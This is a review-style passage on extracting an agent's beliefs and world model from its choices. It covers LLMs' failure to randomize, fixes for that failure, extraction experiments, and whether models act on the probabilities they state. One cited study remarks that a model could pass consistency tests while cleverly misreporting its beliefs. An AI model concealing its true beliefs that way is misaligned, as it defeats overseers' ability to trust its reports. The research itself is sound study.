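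*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) explains such choices as a preference for a mixture over each of its parts. A working-paper version develops a case in which people are cautious about how to value a lottery. As a simplified example, suppose someone has two ways of valuing lotteries and always goes by the lower value. Lottery A is worth 10 on one valuation and 2 on the other, and lottery B is worth 2 and 10. Each is therefore worth 2 by itself. Tossing a coin between them is worth 6 on both valuations, so the person is better off randomizing.

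This theory makes a testable prediction. Adding an option never makes softmax choosers, or people whose tastes change at random, pick an existing option more often. Economists call this property Regularity, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the kind of deliberate mixing they model must violate it. In the example, suppose we add a lottery C that is worth 4 on both valuations. The person always picks C when only A and C are available, but picks A half the time when B is also available.

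A preference for randomizing shouldn't affect either-or queries with known odds, because the agent either wins or loses and a mixture can't beat the better bet. It can matter when the odds are vague. Suppose a robot knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.5, and judges each choice by its worst case. At k = 7 in 20 trials, "at most 7" could be a poor bet if p is 0.5, as could "more than 7" if p is 0.2. Choosing between them with a fair coin wins half the time whatever p is, so the robot prefers to flip the coin.

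It does the same for every k from 4 to 9. For smaller k it always flashes its lamp, and for larger k it always rings. The range of values that the robot considers possible therefore appears as a plateau at one half in the frequencies. Cifuentes's rule picks the last k on the plateau and estimates p as 0.45. Nayebi's rule, which adds up the frequencies, gives 0.325, close to the middle of the robot's range. This estimate is close to the true value only if the range is centred on it.

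### Telling a language model to randomize

Developers sometimes prompt a language model to choose at random, for example to simulate survey respondents or to keep a game player unpredictable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o such instructions 200 times each at temperature 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%. When they asked it to flip a fair coin, it answered heads 85% of the time. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A every time, and when they swapped the probabilities, it answered B.

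Newer models also do badly. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for numbers from 15 named distributions. With 1,000 separate requests per distribution, ten of the models failed a statistical test on all 15, and the other passed only on a coin weighted 70 to 30. Asking for all 1,000 numbers in one response worked a little better, with a median pass rate of 7% and a best of 40%, because a model can balance later numbers against earlier ones, though this means the numbers are no longer independent.

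An opponent can exploit a predictable model. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models guard one of four servers per request and told them to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who knows how often the model guards each server attacks the one it guards least. This attacker would succeed 75% of the time against perfect randomization, but succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models understood that they should guard all the servers equally but didn't.

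Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues found gaps of about 14 between the scores of GPT-4o's two leading options on some targets. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 takes a temperature of 14/ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10 on open models, but the samples still failed the tests and more of the answers became unreadable.

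Training explains part of this. In three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the tuned version sampled worse than its base model, so the loss of variety after tuning also affects how a model follows instructions to randomize. The base models weren't reliable either. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) offer a more general reason in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, where they find that a network needs more capacity and more training steps to learn an even spread of probabilities over next tokens than a concentrated one.

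#### Describing a distribution is easier

Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Asking the model for one random answer at a time, in eight different ways, gave average distances between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking it to write out the probabilities, or a list of examples, gave a distance of 0.03.

That comparison makes description look more accurate than it is, because the prompt already contained the target distribution and the model only had to restate it. In a harder test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the model had to supply the distribution itself. The distribution it described was 0.22 away from people's real answers, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents. Describing is still clearly better, but 0.22 is a large error for someone who wants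 to recover a probability.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with coin flips. Llama 3.1 could usually tell whether 100 flips had come from a coin with a given bias, but was poor at producing such flips. Across 101 target probabilities, its average error was 0.25 when the prompt gave the probability of one outcome and 0.12 when it gave both. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help the models they tested.

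#### What the proposed fixes achieve

Xiao and colleagues propose verbalized rejection sampling. Ordinary software tosses a fair coin and shows the model the result, and the model decides whether to keep it. To get ones with probability 0.35, the model should keep every zero and keep ones with probability 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. If it keeps 70% of the ones instead, ones make up 0.35/0.85 of the kept results, or 41%, an error of 0.06. The same mistake of 0.16 when sampling directly would have given 51%. The error is smaller with rejection sampling because the model has to randomize only when the coin shows a one. In tests, the method cut Llama 3.1's average error from 0.20 to 0.06, although the model often miscalculated the probability of keeping a result.

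*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) needs no external source of randomness. Its prompt tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model might write "k7", add the characters' numerical codes (107 and 55), and take the remainder after dividing the sum by 10. It answers A if the remainder is between 0 and 6. Here the remainder is 2, so it answers A.

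Adding character codes together reduces the bias from each one. If each code is independently odd with probability 0.6, the sum of five codes is odd with probability 0.50016. The characters a language model writes aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for some dependent strings when the model uses a suitable hash function, a formula that scrambles the whole string into one number.

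The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1. Error is measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000, which is 0 for a perfect match. The software generator scores above 0 because each test had only 100 draws.

| Target | Plain instruction | Random string first | Software generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 50/50 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin, 30/70 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, equal chances | 106.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
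| Nine options, one at 36% and the rest at 8% | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

With this prompt, the model also came out about even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, with an average score close to zero. The method doesn't require control over the temperature, so it can work with current reasoning models. It is less reliable for small models, which make arithmetic mistakes, and for models that use only the first character of the string.

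Gu and colleagues found that models did well when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1 and they only had to convert it into a choice. With this help, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the tests for choosing among ten digits and for sampling from a normal distribution. When models wrote code to generate the random numbers instead, the code returned the same numbers from run to run unless the models were told to seed the random number generator with the current time.

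### Which random choices still reveal the odds?

The majority reading requires only that the agent usually favours the better bet. It still works if the agent moves at random after its first choice, or if the agent uses Thompson sampling and its belief is centred near the true value. The reading fails in the game with the thief, where how often a player makes each choice depends on the other player's payoffs. The choices of the cautious robot with vague odds reveal a range for p, but Cifuentes's rule alone would wrongly give a single value.

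Language models that fail to randomize may be easier to read than models that succeed. If an outsider tells GPT-4o to choose each bet in proportion to its chance of success, and the model behaves as it did on the 70/30 target, it will pick the likelier bet every time. The majority reading then needs very few runs. A frequency reading based on the assumption that the model followed the instruction would be badly wrong, because it would treat a 70% chance as certain. Near the switch point, label bias could still distort both readings.

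If a model randomizes accurately, for instance with a random string, the outsider knows its response rule and doesn't have to fit one. On the 20-trial queries, its frequency of flashing at each k would be the chance of more than k openings. Those chances add up to the expected number of openings, np, so dividing the sum by n gives p exactly. The outsider would still have to test, on coins and dice, whether the model follows the instruction to report its odds through its choices. Following that instruction also doesn't require the odds to be right, so the theorem's link between competence and accuracy is lost.

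Offering the robot a bet with known odds restores that link. It can either ring once and see the door open, or draw a red ball from an urn in which a known share u of the balls are red. If it knows p, it should ring only when p is greater than u, so an outsider can find p to within 0.01 by halving the range of u seven times, using goals that need only one ring. But longer goals can't reduce the effect of mistakes. With p = 0.35 and a failure rate of 0.2, even a deterministic robot may choose either option for any u between 0.28 and 0.44. For a robot that randomizes, the failure rate counts double, as before, so the range widens to between 0.21 and 0.58.

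## What have experiments shown so far?

Richens et al. and Lu et al. have tested the extraction procedure in simulations with deterministic agents. A brief arXiv search on December 4, 2026, covering papers since mid-2025, found no study that recovers transition probabilities from a language model's choices. The closest work compares the probabilities that language models state with the decisions they make.

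### A world with 20 states

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent explored by taking random actions for between 500 and 10,000 steps and estimated the transition probabilities from what it saw. For every goal, it then followed the plan that would be best if its estimates were correct. The researchers trained ten agents for each of 11 exploration lengths. They used the run design to extract a model from each agent's choices, without looking at the agent's estimates.

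The table gives the average gap between the extracted probabilities and the true ones.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 4,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.051 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

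More exploration helped at every depth. Longer goals helped up to a depth of about 100 and made almost no difference after that.

The error stops falling because the procedure recovers the agent's own estimate of p, even if that estimate is wrong. If the agent saw the door open on 4 of 10 rings and so estimates p as 0.40, longer goals let the outsider recover that 0.40 more precisely. But if the true value is 0.35, an error of 0.05 remains.

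The size of the remaining error fits this explanation. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, each combination is observed about 100 times. An action has at most five possible results here, so a typical probability is around 0.2, and estimating it from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03. With 500 steps, each combination is observed about five times, which gives an average error of about 0.13. The errors on the deepest goals were 0.031 with 10,000 steps and 0.155 with 500.

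Every agent also failed some goals completely. Small errors in an agent's estimates can cause this on long goals. Suppose the agent believes that p = 0.40 when it is 0.35, and the outsider offers r openings in a row against 100 misses in a row. The agent should back the openings up to r = 41 but does so up to r = 55. At r = 50, its bet is less than a ten-thousandth as likely to succeed as the alternative, so its failure rate is almost exactly 1. Yet the agent chooses correctly at every r outside 42 to 55, and the extracted probability is wrong by only 0.05.

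Richens and colleagues therefore also measured the average failure rate over all the goals in the procedure. For each agent, they found the greatest depth at which this average stayed at or below 0.04. Agents that reached greater depths gave more accurate models, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem. But this trend is across different agents, and those with more exploration both gave better estimates and reached greater depths. For any single agent, the error levels off, as the table shows.

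All of these agents planned with an explicit model. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent is known to have one, and that this works even when the agents violate the theorem's assumptions by a wide margin. It can't show that an agent trained without a model has acquired one, and only the theorem supports that claim.

These experiments also provide little evidence about agents that sample their choices. The agents compared probabilities as small as one in 10¹⁹ exactly, whereas a softmax agent would have chosen between them almost at random. The experiments also relied on a single answer to each query. Neither team tried replacing the planner's choice with a softmax draw, which would have been a simple way to test the effect of sampling.

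### Which transitions does an agent get right?

Lu and colleagues used a similar environment, again with 20 states and 5 actions. They tested ten agents, which usually explored for 4,000 steps. Where an agent had never tried an action, it treated all next states as equally likely. The researchers queried each agent with neighbouring counts and looked at 100 randomly chosen transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

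The experiments focused on the check that decides which transitions to certify. The error on certified transitions shrank as the number of trials grew, while the error on the others stayed high however long the goals were. With 100 trials and an assumed failure rate of 0.01, the average error on certified transitions works out to about 0.003.

Much of this accuracy follows from the check itself, because the check uses the true probability. Suppose that with the same settings an agent first backs "exactly r" at r = 35, which gives an estimate of 0.351. The check then passes only if the true p is between 0.344 and 0.359, so a transition with a larger error can't be certified.

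A rough calculation suggests that certification in this environment was mostly luck. With 4,000 steps, an agent saw each state-action pair about 40 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.35 had a standard error of 0.075. The last column below gives the chance that such an estimate falls close enough to the truth to pass.

| Assumed failure rate | Trials | Transitions that passed | Expected from chance |
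|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.3% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 3.2% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 29.2% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 400 | 24.7% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 100 | 40.2% | 42% |

The certificate is more informative when an agent knows some places much better than others. Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with 625 states. An agent explored it for 30,000 random steps, an average of fewer than ten observations per combination of state and action, and a random walk visits some parts of a maze far more often than others. The researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it walked into walls and got stuck in loops. This is a sensible use of the method, but they chose where to put the objects and compared only two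 tasks.

By contrast, in their 100-state environment based on Atari games, the average error under the strictest filter rose from 0.028 with 10 trials to 0.053 with 100. The figures change with the filter's setting, so they presumably describe certified transitions, for which the theorem limits the error to about 0.008 at 100 trials and a failure rate of 0.01. Lu and colleagues say these results support their main claims, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers.

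They tested no language models and left stochastic agents to future work. They suggest replacing the single switch with a test of how likely the observed choices are, which would be a form of frequency reading.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Asking a language model directly for a probability takes one question instead of hundreds of runs, but the answer is useful only if it reflects whatever drives the model's decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning might teach a model to state distorted probabilities. Pal and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can report well-calibrated confidence and still not act consistently with it, according to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

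Yamin and colleagues gave medical cases to GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. The researchers used 200 cases per task and repeated each case five times.

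The first test was whether the model's choices moved with the stated probability of illness. As that probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. This happened clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six more, the data were consistent with choices that shifted this way or stayed the same, and in one (Llama on fever) the choices moved the wrong way.

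The other test was whether the decision helped predict who was actually ill once the stated probability was known. If so, the decision contained information that the stated probability left out. A statistical test found such information in all 16 combinations, but there was usually little of it. Adding the decision reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the other three set-ups.

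Neither test assumes a particular response rule. Both allow for softmax choosers and for every random-utility model, the family with random payoff shocks that includes Rust's model. Since the tests don't assume what the language model is trying to achieve, they can show that a stated number doesn't fit the choices, but they can't infer a better one. Yamin and colleagues add that a language model that passes might still be misreporting its beliefs, if it did so cleverly enough.

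Random variation in the stated number could also make a consistent model fail the second test. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is 0.3 in half of the cases and 0.7 in the other half, and these estimates are correct. Each time we ask, it uses the right value with probability 0.8 and the other value otherwise. If it states 0.7, the patient is ill with probability 0.62. If it also diagnoses the illness in a separate conversation, the probability rises to 0.68, and if it rules the illness out, the probability falls to 0.50. The decision adds information even without any concealment, because the two conversations give separate noisy readings of the same estimate. Averaging the stated number over many runs would remove most of this effect.

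Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If half the patients are men, and a model gives a risk of 20% for men and 30% for women, it should give 25% for all patients. The language models were typically off by much more than a standard statistical predictor, and no model was consistently the best. An extracted world model allows a similar check. The extraction procedure estimates the probability of each next state separately, so the estimates for one action may not add up to 1. A large discrepancy would reveal an error even when the true values are unknown.

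### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assume that a model has a hidden degree of belief, z, about each case, and that all its answers about the case, including the probability it states, depend on z plus independent noise. If a single number can predict many different answers, it is reasonable to describe the model as having a belief.

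Researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, at temperature 1. The models assessed 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social-science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked for a probability in some form and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions had stated stakes, such as a bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. That bet is worth taking if the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1), so the thresholds for r = 2, 4, 9 and 19 are 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These bets compare an unknown chance with a known number, like a choice between betting on the event and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with a known share of red balls.

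Their response rule is

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z,

with separate values of α and β for each decision prompt. It resembles the softmax rule but uses the log-odds of the belief instead of the chance of success. With α = 0 and β = 1, the model acts with probability z, which is probability matching. With a large β, it behaves almost deterministically, acting whenever z is above a fixed threshold. The weaker models were closer to a gentle slope, and the stronger ones closer to a threshold.

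Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on some cases, then used a model's probability answers on new cases to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability did more than 90% as well as the other 15 answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible response curve, brought no detectable improvement.

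The rule also carried over to new situations. When the researchers fitted it on two of the three kinds of decision prompt and tested it on the third, or did the same with the three areas, it still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the best models. This is stronger evidence for the rule than a good fit alone, since a flexible formula can fit almost any data.

The main limitation for someone extracting a world model is that the researchers sampled one answer per prompt for each case, so they never observed how often a model makes a given choice in a given case. They estimated the response curve by pooling cases with similar values of z. A model that always gives the same answer to a given case but judges similar cases inconsistently would produce the same curve as a model that answers at random. An outsider therefore can't use the fitted β to convert the choice frequency for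 one particular door into a probability.

The scale of z also comes from the models' stated probabilities, because the method assumes that they average out to z. If a model always stated probabilities that were too high, z would be too high, and the model would appear to act only at overly high odds. The choices alone would give a rough scale, because four perfectly reliable answers at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33% narrow z down to one of five ranges, the last of which runs from one third to 1.

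### How much of the variation comes from the reasoning?

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder studied repeated samples from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model write five separate chains of reasoning about a case without giving a number, then sampled five answers from each chain to the question of how likely the event was. With 30 cases in each area, this produced 750 answers per model per area.

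About half of the variation between answers to the same case came from which chain of reasoning the model had written, and the other half arose after the reasoning. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities stated after the same chain than from those stated after a different one. The belief an outsider recovers therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the particular run.

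Reusing a chain of reasoning to sample several choices saves money, because the model writes the reasoning only once, but it has the same drawback as reusing one wording. If half of the variance comes from the chain, 25 answers from five chains are only about as informative as eight answers from separate runs, and a thousand answers from one chain would be no more informative than two. These figures are for stated probabilities, and nobody seems to have measured this split for choices between two bets.

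### Beliefs, preferences and known odds

Smolin and Wilder also compared the thresholds that models used with those in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed values, but the weaker models often didn't. The weaker models also frequently required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet than when it described the same stakes as the costs of two kinds of mistake. This might be risk aversion, and the researchers don't call it irrational.

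Other work by the group behind the medical study is less encouraging. As *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises it, language models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. An outsider inferring beliefs from such a model's bets would mistake some of its preferences for beliefs. For example, if the stakes imply acting above 20% but the model acts only above 30%, the outsider would take a refusal to mean that z is below 0.20 when it could be as high as 0.30.

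Either-or goals reduce this problem. Both options lead to the same success or the same failure, so cautious and bold agents should both choose the likelier one. But a preference for one of the bets themselves would remain even after swapping the labels.

Most of these studies also lack the correct probability for each case and record only whether the event happened. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* instead prescribes the payoffs and uses tasks with known correct probabilities. A direct test of the extraction procedure on a language model could use such tasks and run each query separately enough times to measure how often the model picks each option.
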